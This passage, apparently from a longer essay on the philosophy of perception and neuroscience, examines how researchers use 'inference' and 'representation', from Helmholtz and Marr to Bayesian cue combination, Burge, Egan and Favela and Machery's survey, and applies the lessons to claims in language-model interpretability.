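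The phrase "unconscious inference" was easy to attack. A person ordinarily makes an inference for reasons and can withdraw it when a reason turns out to be bad, but nobody can withdraw the supposed inference behind the glow. Bennett and Hacker later made a version of this objection when they complained that brains cannot infer anything. The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn criticised the theory behind the phrase, which divided perception into sensations and intellectual processes. If perception is divided this way, whatever the stimulation of the sense organs fails to explain must be the work of the intellect, which leaves no room for a process that goes beyond sensation but is not a kind of thinking.

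Helmholtz stopped using the phrase, though for a different reason. Arthur Schopenhauer and his followers had used it for an idea that Helmholtz thought obscure and unjustified, and he didn't want his idea confused with theirs. In the same passage of his address, he still described the process as an elementary one underlying all thought, although it lacks the careful checking of each step in scientific inference.

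His claim that experience matters could be tested under either name. In one experiment he looked through prisms that shifted the scene to one side. He reached for objects and missed, but after practice he reached accurately, and when he removed the prisms he missed in the opposite direction. Experience had changed how he used what he saw, but this does not show that all spatial vision is learned, since an innate system might also adjust itself. Calling the adjustment an inference would not help decide between these possibilities.

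Helmholtz was just as explicit about what it means for a sensation to stand for something. He called sensations signs of their causes, as opposed to images. An image has to resemble its object, but a sign only has to be the same whenever the same object produces it in the same circumstances. If a kind of berry turns red and sweet as it ripens, the sensations of red and sweetness will occur together, though neither resembles anything in the berry. Helmholtz's working definitions were enough for his readers to understand his claims, whether or not the two words had an agreed meaning.

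### Gibson's rejection of inference

The American psychologist James Gibson rejected both the phrase "unconscious inference" and the process it described. Helmholtz had assumed that the light reaching the eyes doesn't fully determine what is out there, so the perceiver has to add something. Gibson thought this seemed true only because researchers imagined an eye looking at a still picture. People walk about and turn their heads, and the light reaching them contains patterns that depend directly on the layout of their surroundings.

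The horizon, for example, lies at the height of the observer's eyes on level ground. If it crosses a tree halfway up, the tree is twice that height, or 3.2 metres for an observer whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground. This is true whether the tree is 20 metres away or 200, so the observer does not have to work out its distance first. Gibson said that perceivers "pick up" such information and need neither inferences nor internal representations to do so.

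Part of this disagreement is about words. A visual system that uses the horizon has to relate the tree's height in the image to the horizon line, and calling that inference or picking up information doesn't change what the observer sees. But whether the light contains enough information is a factual question, and the answer depends on the situation. An Ames room has a back wall with one corner much farther away than the other, but through a peephole the room looks rectangular, and people crossing it seem to grow or shrink. A rectangular room could send the same light through the peephole, so the observer must be relying on something besides the light. When she walks in with both eyes open, she has much more information, as Gibson would expect.

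Avoiding the word "representation" also had a drawback. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr quote the vision scientist Ken Nakayama, who left open why Gibson and his followers avoided it. But in 1994 he called their lack of interest in what happens inside the perceiver a major limitation, because neuroscience and the measurement of perception were making rapid progress. Even if the horizon determines the height of the tree, that does not explain how a visual system finds the horizon.

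### Marr's construction of representations

David Marr, whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982, thought Gibson had badly underestimated this difficulty. He described vision as a series of computations that turn an image into a description of the shapes and positions of objects. For each computation, he asked what was computed and why, which procedure could compute it, and how nerve cells could carry out that procedure.

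Marr did define "representation", as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. The decimal numeral 37 makes explicit that a number contains three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral 100101 makes its powers of two explicit. Both stand for the same number, but it is easier to see from the decimal numeral that the number is not a multiple of ten. This definition was useful for designing a visual system because it directed attention to the form in which each stage supplies information to the next. It does not explain what makes a brain state stand for one thing rather than another.

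In their work on edges, Marr and his colleague Ellen Hildreth proposed that the visual system smooths the image and then looks for zero-crossings. Suppose that, after smoothing, the brightness along a row of the image is 10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30, 30. The steps from each value to the next are 0, 2, 8, 8, 2, 0, and the changes between those steps are 2, 6, 0, −6, −2. The second list passes through zero where brightness is rising fastest, and this is the zero-crossing. We can check the arithmetic without deciding what a zero-crossing represents. It may come from the edge of an object, the border of a shadow or a line between two colours of paint.

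An image also does not determine depth, since infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could produce the same two-dimensional pattern of light. Marr's followers therefore looked for regularities in the world that would let a visual system choose one scene over the others. Researchers have several names for the resulting rules. Ganson and colleagues report that Stephen Palmer calls them heuristic assumptions, which lead the visual system to "inferences" about the most likely scene, while others call them constraints. Alan Gilchrist, who studies how people see shades of grey, prefers the term anchoring rules.

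One of Gilchrist's rules is that the surface reflecting the most light looks white. This explains why people often see shades correctly under different lighting, and it also predicts errors. Black paper alone in a spotlight in a dark room should look much lighter than black, then darken when someone puts a white sheet next to it in the same beam, and viewers report both effects. Palmer could say that the visual system has made a false assumption and Gilchrist that an anchoring rule has applied, but both would expect the same illusion.

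### Combining sight and touch

Bayesian models make the comparison of possible scenes quantitative. They combine how probable the sensory evidence would be if a given scene were present with how probable that scene was beforehand. For a bar that someone both sees and touches, the rule is:

p(height | sight, touch) ∝ p(sight | height) × p(touch | height) × p(height)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, gives the probability of each height before the person sees or touches the bar.

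Suppose that sight gives an estimate of 55 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch gives 53 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A standard deviation measures how much estimates scatter when the person judges the same bar repeatedly. Suppose also that the errors of the two senses are independent and follow the normal bell-shaped distribution, and that no height was more probable than another beforehand. The best estimate is then an average in which each sense's weight is proportional to one divided by its squared standard deviation:

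- Sight: 1/1² = 1
- Touch: 1/2² = 0.25
- Weight of sight: 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8
- Weight of touch: 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2
- Combined estimate: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 53 = 54.6 mm
- Standard deviation of the combined estimate: √(1/(1 + 0.25)) ≈ 0.89 mm

These weights give the least scatter of any weighted average. With equal weights, the estimate would be 54 mm and its standard deviation about 1.12 mm, which is larger than for sight alone. A prior is weighted in the same way as the two senses. If the person expected bars of about 50 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the estimate would fall to about 53.8 mm.

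In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published an experiment that tested this rule. Observers judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between finger and thumb, using devices that pushed back as a solid object would. In each trial they examined two ridges in turn and said which was taller. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, using four levels of scatter.

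The experimenters first tested sight and touch separately to measure how much each sense's estimates varied. If visual estimates have a standard deviation of 1 mm, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 mm. An observer should then correctly pick out a ridge that is 1.4 mm taller than another in about 84 per cent of trials. Working backwards from the percentages, an experimenter can calculate the standard deviation of each sense's estimates and predict the weights before testing the two senses together.

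In the main trials, the seen and felt heights of one of the two ridges sometimes differed by a few millimetres. Ernst and Banks worked out how tall an ordinary ridge had to be to seem equal to it. When the dots were clear, the matching height was close to the seen height. As the dots became noisier, it moved towards the felt height, roughly as predicted from the separate measurements. When the two senses were about equally reliable, observers could also detect smaller differences in height with both than with either alone. The rule predicts the greatest benefit in this case, because combining two equally reliable senses reduces the standard deviation by about 29 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the invented example.

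None of these predictions depends on calling the process inference. Someone who objects to the word can describe observers' choices as following a weighted average, with weights that depend on the scatter of each sense, and still calculate the same 54.6 mm. A pair of springs can also produce that number, though nobody would say that springs infer the height of a bar. If one spring pulls a pointer towards 55 on a scale and another, a quarter as stiff, pulls it towards 53, the pointer comes to rest at 54.6.

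But the springs would not change their stiffness if the view became foggy, whereas the observers gave less weight to sight when it became less reliable. A researcher who wants "inference" to mean more than arriving at the right average could require this kind of adjustment. In 2009 Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a stricter test for Bayesian models in general. After people have learned one task, the experimenter changes one part of it, such as the prior, and checks whether they correctly combine the new part with what they already know. Someone who had only learned which response goes with which stimulus would have to start again. A researcher who used "inference" in this stricter sense would also be predicting that people pass the test, and could be wrong.

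Loose wording has caused problems elsewhere in vision science. A person's image on the retina shrinks as she walks away, but she does not seem to shrink nearly as much, an effect psychologists call size constancy. An experimenter can ask an observer how much of the view an object takes up, how large it looks, or how large it really is. *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* (Springle, 2019) describes a 1977 review by V. R. Carlson, which found that these questions produce different answers. Observers asked for the real size often gave the right size or one that was too large, while those asked how large the object looked often gave one that was slightly too small. Earlier experimenters had not always controlled which question they were asking, so their results were ambiguous. Researchers could leave "inference" undefined in the height experiment because nobody had to interpret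 the word to produce the data, whereas observers in the constancy studies had to interpret an unclear question in order to answer it.

### Whether the science needs representations

The success of these models does not settle whether perceptual states really represent anything. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that they do. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that vision science explains how people perceive the world accurately and when they experience illusions, so it must refer to states that can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge thinks "representation" is already a legitimate scientific term because successful explanations use it. He rejects the demand by some philosophers that it first be defined in terms of information, causes or biological function.

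His argument can be put like this:

1. We have reason to accept what our best explanations cannot do without.
2. Vision science's best explanations cannot do without perceptual states that are accurate or inaccurate.
3. A state with such accuracy conditions represents something.
4. We therefore have reason to accept that perceptual states represent, even if nobody can define representation in other terms.

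Burge accepts only some uses of the word "representation". Gross explains Burge's distinction with two examples in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*. A salmon returning to its breeding ground moves its head from side to side and swims towards the side where the chemical traces are stronger. This explains how it stays on course, and saying that the salmon represents the direction of its breeding ground adds nothing. Newspaper print, in contrast, looks black both indoors and in sunlight, even though the black ink in sunlight reflects far more light than the white paper does indoors. Burge argues that the best explanations of this describe how the visual system separates the colour of a surface from the light falling on it, and that they need states that attribute a colour to the surface, correctly or incorrectly.

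Burge also denies that the visual system literally infers the colour. The rules that describe its processes need not appear inside it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a perceptual system no more represents the principles it follows than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. He takes "represents" literally but treats "infers" as a metaphor. A researcher with evidence that one of these words applies to a system cannot assume that the other does too.

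Springle objects to the second premise of Burge's argument. Marr thought vision is for finding out "what is where by looking", but researchers in active vision build systems for guiding particular actions. One such system might turn a surveillance camera to follow a moving figure without identifying it. If an animal's vision evolved to guide its actions, it may work well without describing the world accurately. The philosopher Kathleen Akins made a similar point about our sense of temperature, which exaggerates some changes and so reflects how the outside temperature affects us more than the temperature itself. The success of models built on the assumption that vision aims at accuracy is not enough to show that it does.

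Burge answers that perceptual constancies, like that of the newspaper print, provide the evidence, because they show a system separating facts about the world from effects on the perceiver. But Ganson and colleagues point out that people see distance by comparing the images in their two eyes, a process that need not involve any constancy of the kind psychologists study. Gross identifies a further limitation, which Burge accepts. The salmon also keeps a steady course through changing water, so it has a constancy of a kind. For Burge, a constancy is perceptual when its mechanism works with representations. Finding a constancy therefore cannot settle a dispute about whether a system represents.

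Michael Rescorla defends realism about representation by appealing to Bayesian models. These models assign probabilities to hypotheses about the world, such as that a bar is 55 mm tall, and explain illusions by showing how such hypotheses interact with noisy evidence. He argues that the models' mathematical precision and success give us good reason to think that perceptual states really represent properties such as height. Springle replies that this does not strengthen the weakest part of Burge's case, because Bayesian models also start from the assumption that perception's function is to estimate such properties. The Bayesian approach also fits poorly with Burge's denial that perceptual systems make inferences.

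The philosopher Frances Egan accepts the models but gives representation a smaller role in them. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan, 2018) divides an explanation of vision into a theory and a gloss. The theory includes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the procedure and structures that compute it, and facts about how the mechanism's states vary with things in the environment. According to Egan, the theory is enough to explain why the system succeeds and sometimes fails. The gloss is a description of what the states represent, and it connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to understand, such as seeing where things are.

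Egan thinks the choice of content depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain. Philosophers have long argued about whether a state in a frog's visual system represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. In her view, "fly" may suit an account of how the frog lives in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" may suit an account of how its visual system works. Once a researcher has chosen "fly", the state misrepresents whenever something else triggers it. Content words can also be useful before there is much of a theory. Marr could call a structure an "edge" while he was still working out how the visual system would compute and use it.

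Suppose that the bar in the invented example is 54 mm tall and that the observer, who estimates 54.6 mm, opens her fingers slightly too wide to grasp it. For Burge, her perceptual state represents the wrong height, and this error explains the movement. For Egan, the theory already explains the movement by specifying which number the mechanism computes, how this number usually varies with the height of bars, and how it controls the hand. On Egan's view, "she misperceives the height" is a convenient summary of this explanation.

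Burge can reply that an illusion is an error, so a theory that leaves out accuracy omits part of what vision science set out to explain. This is a good reason to keep talking about accuracy, but Egan also does so, in the gloss. The height experiment cannot decide between them because both would predict the same choices and movements. They disagree about which parts of a successful explanation describe the perceiver and which reflect the interests of the person explaining.

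### How far the precedent applies to trained networks

Vision science shows that researchers can make precise, testable claims while they disagree about "inference" and "representation". This precedent supports using such words early in interpretability research, provided the rest of each claim is as definite as in the height experiment. Ernst and Banks had measured the scatter of each sense's estimates and could predict the weights from it. Similarly, if the team with the truth direction says in advance how much steering should change the model's answers, and for which statements, others can test that prediction without agreeing on what "represents" means. The precedent does not justify adding that the model therefore knows which statements are true, just as the height experiment does not show that part of an observer's brain has reasons for its estimate.

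Egan's account would make "represents" easy to apply to networks. On her view, researchers posit representations if their model of an ability identifies the internal states that matter to it and assigns them contents. She says that patterns of activation in an artificial neural network can qualify. But the team would have to treat the content as partly its own choice, made for the sake of an explanation. It could not present "this direction represents truth" as a discovery of the same kind as "changing this direction changes the answers". On Burge's view the content could be a discovery, but the team would have to show that explanations of the network need states with accuracy conditions. Several differences between networks and visual systems affect whether the team could show this.

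A person who sees a bar can compare it with another, reach for it or report its height, and an experimenter can check each response against the actual bar. A language model's behaviour, by contrast, is mostly text, and text that repeats what people commonly say can look the same as text that depends on what is true. But researchers can read and alter every activation in a network, while vision scientists often have to work out internal processes from what observers do. It may be easier to find out how a network computes its answers than how a person sees height, but harder to find out what those computations are about.

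The functions of the two systems also differ. Burge holds that the function of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". He distinguishes this from biological usefulness even in animals, because a mechanism that detects predators may help an animal survive by raising many false alarms. Training gives a language model a more explicit aim, but in the first and longest stage that aim is to predict the next token of a text. If the text contains a common mistake, the model does better by predicting the mistake. Later stages may reward correct answers, but only as far as the people or programs judging them can recognise them. Nobody can therefore assume that a state inside the model has the function of being accurate about the world.

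Burge thinks that what a state represents depends partly on how the individual or its ancestors interacted with their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes two people who are physically alike but live in different environments. Only one may be able to think about water, because only one has encountered it or heard about it from others. Evolution and learning shaped human vision through contact with the surfaces and objects that people now see. A language model trained only on text has had no such contact with Lima, though it has processed many sentences by people who have. Burge allows that people can acquire concepts from others through language, but he has in mind people who already perceive and think, so his theory does not show that training on text is enough. A network trained to estimate distances from photographs, with measured distances as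 the correct answers, has a history and a function much closer to those of an eye, so the precedent applies to it more directly.

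## Whether vagueness about "representation" has harmed neuroscience

Ernst and Banks's results did not depend on the word "inference". Neuroscientists often rely more on "represents", because they use it to state their findings, such as that a brain area represents faces or a neuron represents an animal's location. Two researchers who understand the word differently may accept the same finding but disagree about what it implies. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think this vagueness has damaged the field, while others think it is harmless or even useful.

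### A survey about a brain area that responds to faces

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery studied how researchers use the word "representation". They described invented experiments of a familiar kind and asked whether certain words fitted the results. They did not ask for definitions, because people who use a word competently may still define it badly.

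Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised the survey on blogs, mailing lists and social media. 736 people completed it. They then excluded anyone who was not at least a graduate student, could not say what the study was about or gave the same number for every answer. They also limited the analysis to neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, so the survey provides no direct evidence about computer scientists who study artificial networks. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply that about 520 people remained after these exclusions, roughly a third of them neuroscientists.

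In a typical description, volunteers look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while researchers record activity in the fusiform face area, a region known for responding strongly to faces. Participants saw a graph of the activity and rated six statements about it from 1 ("strongly agree") through 4 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three statements used intentional vocabulary (the activity represents the faces, is about them, or identifies them), two used causal vocabulary (it responds to the faces or processes them), and one was that it carries information about them.

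Every participant took part in four studies. In three of them, Favela and Machery varied the description between participants to test whether this affected their ratings.

| Study | What the description varied | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The recording came from one neuron or from the whole area | No detectable effect among neuroscientists or psychologists |
| Specificity | The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; no clear effect among neuroscientists |
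| Function | The area's activity merely correlated with faces, or also contributed to a larger network | No detectable effect |
| Error | One version only, in which the area responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

On average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represents faces. They were just as hesitant about "is about" and "identifies", but they accepted that the area responds to faces, processes them and carries information about them. The average of 4 came from answers clustered around the middle of the scale, not from a split between 1 and 7. The three disciplines differed little. Yet when Favela and Machery asked the same people whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority said yes.

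Favela and Machery registered their predictions beforehand, and two failed. They had expected scientists to treat all six descriptions alike and to be willing to say that a brain area misrepresents something. These failures make it less likely that the two designed the survey, knowingly or not, to produce the answers they got.

### From hesitation to a defective concept

The survey shows how researchers rated some statements. Favela and Machery's conclusion about the concept of representation needs further steps:

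1. Someone with a precise concept of representation can say what a brain state needs in order to be a representation, and what follows if it is one.
2. Neuroscientists, and to a lesser extent psychologists, were hesitant about a standard example, and most of the differences between the versions did not affect their answers.
3. Their concept is therefore imprecise.
4. An imprecise concept can cause disputes that no evidence will settle.
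5. Researchers should therefore reform the concept or eliminate it.

They did not take a side between reforming the concept of representation and eliminating it. Reforming it would mean defining it more precisely, for instance by specifying how a representation must depend on what it represents and how the brain must use it. Eliminating it would mean describing results in terms of causes, information and the dynamics of neural activity, which most participants already found acceptable.

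The third step is open to doubt, because people can hesitate over a case without being unsure what a word means. Doctors define anaemia by the amount of haemoglobin in the blood, so a doctor who sees only a photograph of a pale man might neither agree nor disagree that he is anaemic, even though her concept of anaemia is precise. Neuroscientists may likewise have wanted more information about the brain area. Favela and Machery can reply that they told some participants more about the area's function, and that this made no difference to their answers about "represents".

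But that information may have been the wrong kind. The philosopher Ben Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, points out that they varied only what participants read about the area's contribution to a larger system. "Function" can also mean what something evolved to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise that helps doctors examine it, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. If researchers think a representation needs a function of this kind, the study could not have detected that view. Many participants would also have known already that the fusiform face area helps people recognise faces, so those who read only about a correlation may have assumed it had that function.

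The ratings for error are even harder to interpret. In *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, Favela and Machery conclude from them that the concept is confused as well as unclear. By "confused" they mean that researchers use one word both for representations, which can be wrong, and for natural signs such as smoke, which cannot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that scientists want to know a lot about what a brain area is doing before they say it has made a mistake. Machery conceded that the data could not rule this out, but he thought it less likely because the fusiform face area is so familiar. Researchers who are unsure whether the area represents faces also have no reason to agree that it misrepresents a house as a face. Their reluctance to say so may therefore come from the same uncertainty, and not be evidence that the concept is also confused.

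In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery claim that neuroscientists and psychologists "do not really know" what "representation" means. This is a reasonable explanation of the ratings, but the survey did not test it against others. Andrew Richmond, another critic, suggests that participants might also have been cautious because philosophers were asking.

### Concepts that do more than sort

Richmond objects mainly to the final step. In his commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, he accepts that researchers cannot confidently sort brain activity into representations and everything else. But he argues that this is a reason to reform the concept only if sorting is what the concept contributes to neuroscience, or if its other contributions depend on sorting.

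He compares it with "virus" in research on disinformation. Researchers who treat a false story as a virus use epidemic models to study how it spreads, without believing that it contains genetic material. Engineers similarly apply the mathematics of fluids to traffic. Asking them to rate the statement "this traffic is a fluid" would not show whether the mathematics helps. *Experimental philosophy of science*, which develops the same criticism, adds that concepts direct researchers' attention, suggest questions and help laboratories understand one another's work.

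Richmond uses an example in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* to explain what the word "represents" might contribute. Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. She can measure its voltages, but she will understand it sooner if she treats some as 1s and others as 0s and guesses that a certain circuit adds numbers. She can then use arithmetic as a model of the circuit and check whether the voltages change as the sums require. By thinking of the voltages as representing numbers, she knows which part of the circuit to compare with which part of the model. Richmond holds that it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the voltages really represent numbers.

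He gives the real example of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears calculated the movements of the Sun and Moon. When researchers argue about what one of its parts represents, they are arguing about which astronomical relationship best models the way it moves. Some disputes in neuroscience might be understood the same way. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and researchers have debated whether they represent where the animal is or where it intends to go. Researchers could record the cells while the animal is in the same spot on its way to different goals. If their firing depends on the goal, a model that uses only the current location is incomplete, however "represents" is defined.

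The comparison with "virus" has a weakness, because researchers on disinformation know they are using a metaphor and would presumably reject the statement that a false story is a virus. Favela and Machery's participants did not reject "represents", and most said that cognition does involve representations. They seem to mean the word literally in some cases without being sure which. But Richmond's argument requires only that a concept can help researchers build and test models even if they cannot say what falls under it. He adds that he has not shown that "representation" does help, and that finding out would require experiments.

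### Ambiguity that research has yet to remove

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the vagueness on other grounds. Some philosophers of science defend imprecise concepts by pointing to their benefits. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think that this cannot justify the ambiguity of "neural representation", because nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh the harm. They argue instead that researchers cannot yet avoid it:

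1. Neuroscientists use the concept mainly in order to explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory.
2. They do not yet agree on what a successful explanation would look like. It might refer to single neurons, to whole networks or to patterns of change over time.
3. They therefore cannot say which properties of the brain will turn out to matter, or which things in the world those properties must be related to.
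4. Any precise definition given now would rule out some of these possibilities without evidence.
5. If the research is to continue, researchers must tolerate some ambiguity.

The main example is the glow people see when they press on an eye, which Helmholtz also discussed. It shows that neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Yet scientists say that these neurons represent light, because only the response to light has a recognised role in vision. A list of everything the neurons respond to would not explain this choice, because it also depends on which ability scientists are trying to explain.

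The example supports the first step, but also shows that neuroscientists can be fairly precise once they know what an ability requires. They know from the neurons' role in vision that the neurons represent light, so they can describe the glow as an error, in which the neurons signal light that is not there. This fits poorly with the conclusion that neuroscientists ignore function and cannot distinguish representations from smoke. Neuroscientists may use a stricter concept when they explain a familiar ability than when they rate a short description of an unfamiliar experiment.

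A reader's comment on the essay raised two objections. The first is that scientists cannot recognise success if they haven't specified the goal that is supposed to define the concept. This is only partly fair, because scientists can recognise some progress without a complete theory. For example, an account of the retina that predicts which injuries cause which kinds of blindness is better than one that doesn't. But the objection shows that "we will know what we are looking for when we find it" gives nobody a reason to withdraw a claim in the meantime.

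The other objection, which also underlies the same reader's criticism of the comparison with homology, is that "represents" brings meaning into a description of physical causes. The reader calls this a category error rather than imprecision, and thinks neuroscience should use only correlations and causes, because talk of representation adds nothing to its explanations or predictions. If the objection is right, neither more research nor better definitions would solve the problem.

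Someone who accepts this objection can still say that the retina's neurons respond to both light and pressure, and that their response to light is what enables animals to find their way around. That statement is entirely causal, and it contains most of what a neuroscientist wants to say with "the neurons represent light", so the word "represent" may well be dispensable in this case. The neuroscientist has not necessarily made a category error, because she may be using the word as shorthand for the causal statement. She would make one if she went on to assume that the neurons understand or mean something, which the causal statement does not support.

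Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa accept some unclear uses of "representation", but not using the word merely for professional gain or for anything other than explaining cognitive abilities. Their argument shows that the field cannot yet choose one final definition, but a researcher can still say in her own paper whether she means that a neuron correlates with light or that the animal relies on that correlation to see. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen neuroscientists, philosophers and others disagreed about the right definition, so they similarly suggested a catalogue of senses from which authors could choose.

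### Favela and Machery's change of position

In their later précis, Favela and Machery doubt both of their remedies. They write that reform is unlikely to succeed because philosophers have had little influence on how neuroscientists use the word, and that elimination may be impractical because the word is so widespread. They suggest that researchers instead accept the vagueness and try to understand how it helps them, an approach they call an "epistemology of the imprecise", after the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger. A molecular biologist and a biologist who studies behaviour can discuss genes because neither insists on an exact meaning, and "representation" may help people from different fields in the same way.

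Machery explained this position in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), a discussion published by the neuroscientist and podcast host Paul Middlebrooks. Machery called the suggestion speculative and said he had become sceptical of reform because other researchers tend to ignore or change a proposed definition. The philosopher Rosa Cao, a former neuroscientist, gave temperature as a counterexample, since scientists successfully refined that concept through their own work. Machery agreed but noted that, on one historian's account, this took them hundreds of years. Favela still preferred to get rid of "representation" altogether, so the more tolerant position appeals less to him than to Machery.

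They go further than Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa by suggesting that the vagueness may be useful, but they have not measured any benefit. Two groups that use the same loose word may find a connection that a stricter vocabulary would have hidden, or each may come to believe that the other has confirmed its theory. The example of the gene shows that a loose word can help researchers find such a connection, but not how often it leads them to believe that others have confirmed their theories.

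The neuroscientist John Krakauer rejected the suggestion. In the abstract of *Where did real representations go*, he calls imprecision a "sad fate" for such an important concept. He told Middlebrooks that anyone who spent a week on a neurology ward would stop doubting that mental representations exist, because patients with Alzheimer's disease lose them. He objects to also using the word for neural activity that carries information about a stimulus. He argues that when neuroscientists call both "representation", they appear to have begun explaining thinking when they have only found a correlation.

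According to Krakauer, neuroscientists who study the stretch reflex, in which a muscle contracts when stretched, rarely say that the sensors in the muscle represent its length, even though the sensors' activity correlates with it. Those who find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, readily say that it represents something. Krakauer thinks that the choice of word depends on the topic rather than the evidence. Machery found this plausible and proposed to test it by analysing the wording of published papers.

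Cao agreed with much of this but saw no need to restrict the word. Researchers come to neuroscience from different fields, and she thinks it is fine for them to use "representation" in their own ways as long as they keep the meanings distinct. The harm comes when a philosopher reads that neurons represent faces and concludes that science has shown that conscious mental representations exist. Krakauer replied that people don't keep the meanings distinct in practice, and that students had told him they were confused.

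Egan, who treats content as part of a gloss on a theory, gave a further reason to defend some of these uses. Brain processes are complicated, and saying that part of a frog's brain represents a fly draws attention to the connection that explains how the frog catches its prey. She suggested that such language also helps neuroscientists justify their research to funding committees, which want to know about seeing and deciding. Like Krakauer, she thinks neuroscientists mostly have in mind correlation, causation or information. Machery replied that participants in the survey readily accepted causal descriptions but hesitated over "represents", so they cannot have taken the two to be synonyms. That is a good objection to the claim that the words mean the same, but Egan can answer that she was describing why researchers choose the word in their work, which the survey did not examine.

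### Evidence of harm beyond uncertainty

Several of these critics say the word has done harm, but none has measured that harm. Machery thinks the word steers researchers towards some kinds of explanation and away from others. Inman Harvey, commenting on Favela and Machery's précis, says the word has biased designers of artificial neural networks towards systems that pass information in one direction through a series of stages. Both may be right, but researchers may also prefer such designs because they work well or are easier to train.

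An experiment could separate these explanations. *Experimental philosophy of science* describes work in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo described the functions of a simple system to one group of people and its mechanism to another. The groups then judged differently what caused what. Someone could give two groups of neuroscientists the same recordings, telling one group that the activity represents faces and the other that it correlates with seeing them. If members of the first group were more likely to conclude that a patient who lost the recorded brain area could no longer recognise faces, the word would have misled them, because the recordings alone do not support that conclusion.

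There is better evidence that the word sometimes conveys very little. The Transmitter describes studies that found activity correlated with an animal's movements and choices across much of the brain, even in areas that process the earliest stages of sensation. If any correlation counts as representation, most of the brain represents movement, and saying that a particular area does so conveys almost nothing about it. The same problem affects methods that work like probes, such as multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which researchers train a classifier to tell from a brain scan whether someone is looking at, say, a face or a house. As with a probe, the classifier can be accurate whether or not the brain uses the information. Favela and Machery argue that it is hard to say what such methods reveal without a clearer concept of representation.

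Favela and Machery's most specific example of harm is a dispute about how people understand words. Reading "kick" can activate parts of the brain that control leg movements. Some neuroscientists take this activity to be part of the reader's concept of kicking. Critics reply that it is incidental, because the reader understands the word by other means and the activity then spreads to the areas for movement. Reading about lemons can make a person's mouth water, after all, but few people would say that saliva is part of their concept of a lemon. Favela and Machery think the two sides are unlikely to settle the dispute without a clearer and more measurable concept of representation.

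But experiments can settle much of the dispute without a definition of "representation". If the activity appears only after someone has understood the word, it cannot have helped them understand it. Researchers can also interfere with the activity. In 2005, Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate areas that control the arm or the leg while people decided whether strings of letters were words. Stimulating the arm area led to faster responses to arm words such as "pick" than to leg words such as "kick", and stimulating the leg area had the opposite effect. This is evidence that these areas can influence how people process such words, although recognising a word is not the same as understanding it. On the other side, some patients with brain damage can no longer use tools properly but can still name them and say what they are for.

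The vagueness of "representation" is an obstacle only for some results. Suppose that disrupting the leg area slows people's judgments about the meaning of "kick" from 600 to 620 milliseconds but causes no extra mistakes. One researcher might say that the area is part of the concept because it contributes to understanding, and another that it isn't because people understand "kick" without it. They would agree about what the area does, so more experiments of this kind would not resolve their disagreement. If people instead became unable to tell kicking from punching, the critics could no longer call the activity incidental, however anyone defined "representation".

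Favela and Machery are therefore right that such a dispute could stall over "representation", or over "concept", which is no clearer. But they do not show that this one has stalled over either word. They cite a paper from each side and predict that the disagreement will continue, but they do not establish that the two sides already agree about timing, the effects of interference and what patients can still do. Until the two sides agree on those facts, defining "representation" would settle only part of their disagreement.

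## How to tell that a word needs clarifying

The dispute over "kick" needed more facts before a definition, but other disputes need the definition first. Four tests can help someone reading a paper or revising a draft tell which is needed. The tests detect different problems, so a word may pass one and fail another.

### Replace the word with a meaningless label

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). McDermott advised the researcher to call it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that G0034 does some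 part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed.

A reader can apply this to a paper by listing its conclusions, replacing the suspect word throughout with a label that means only what the researchers measured, and checking which conclusions no longer follow.

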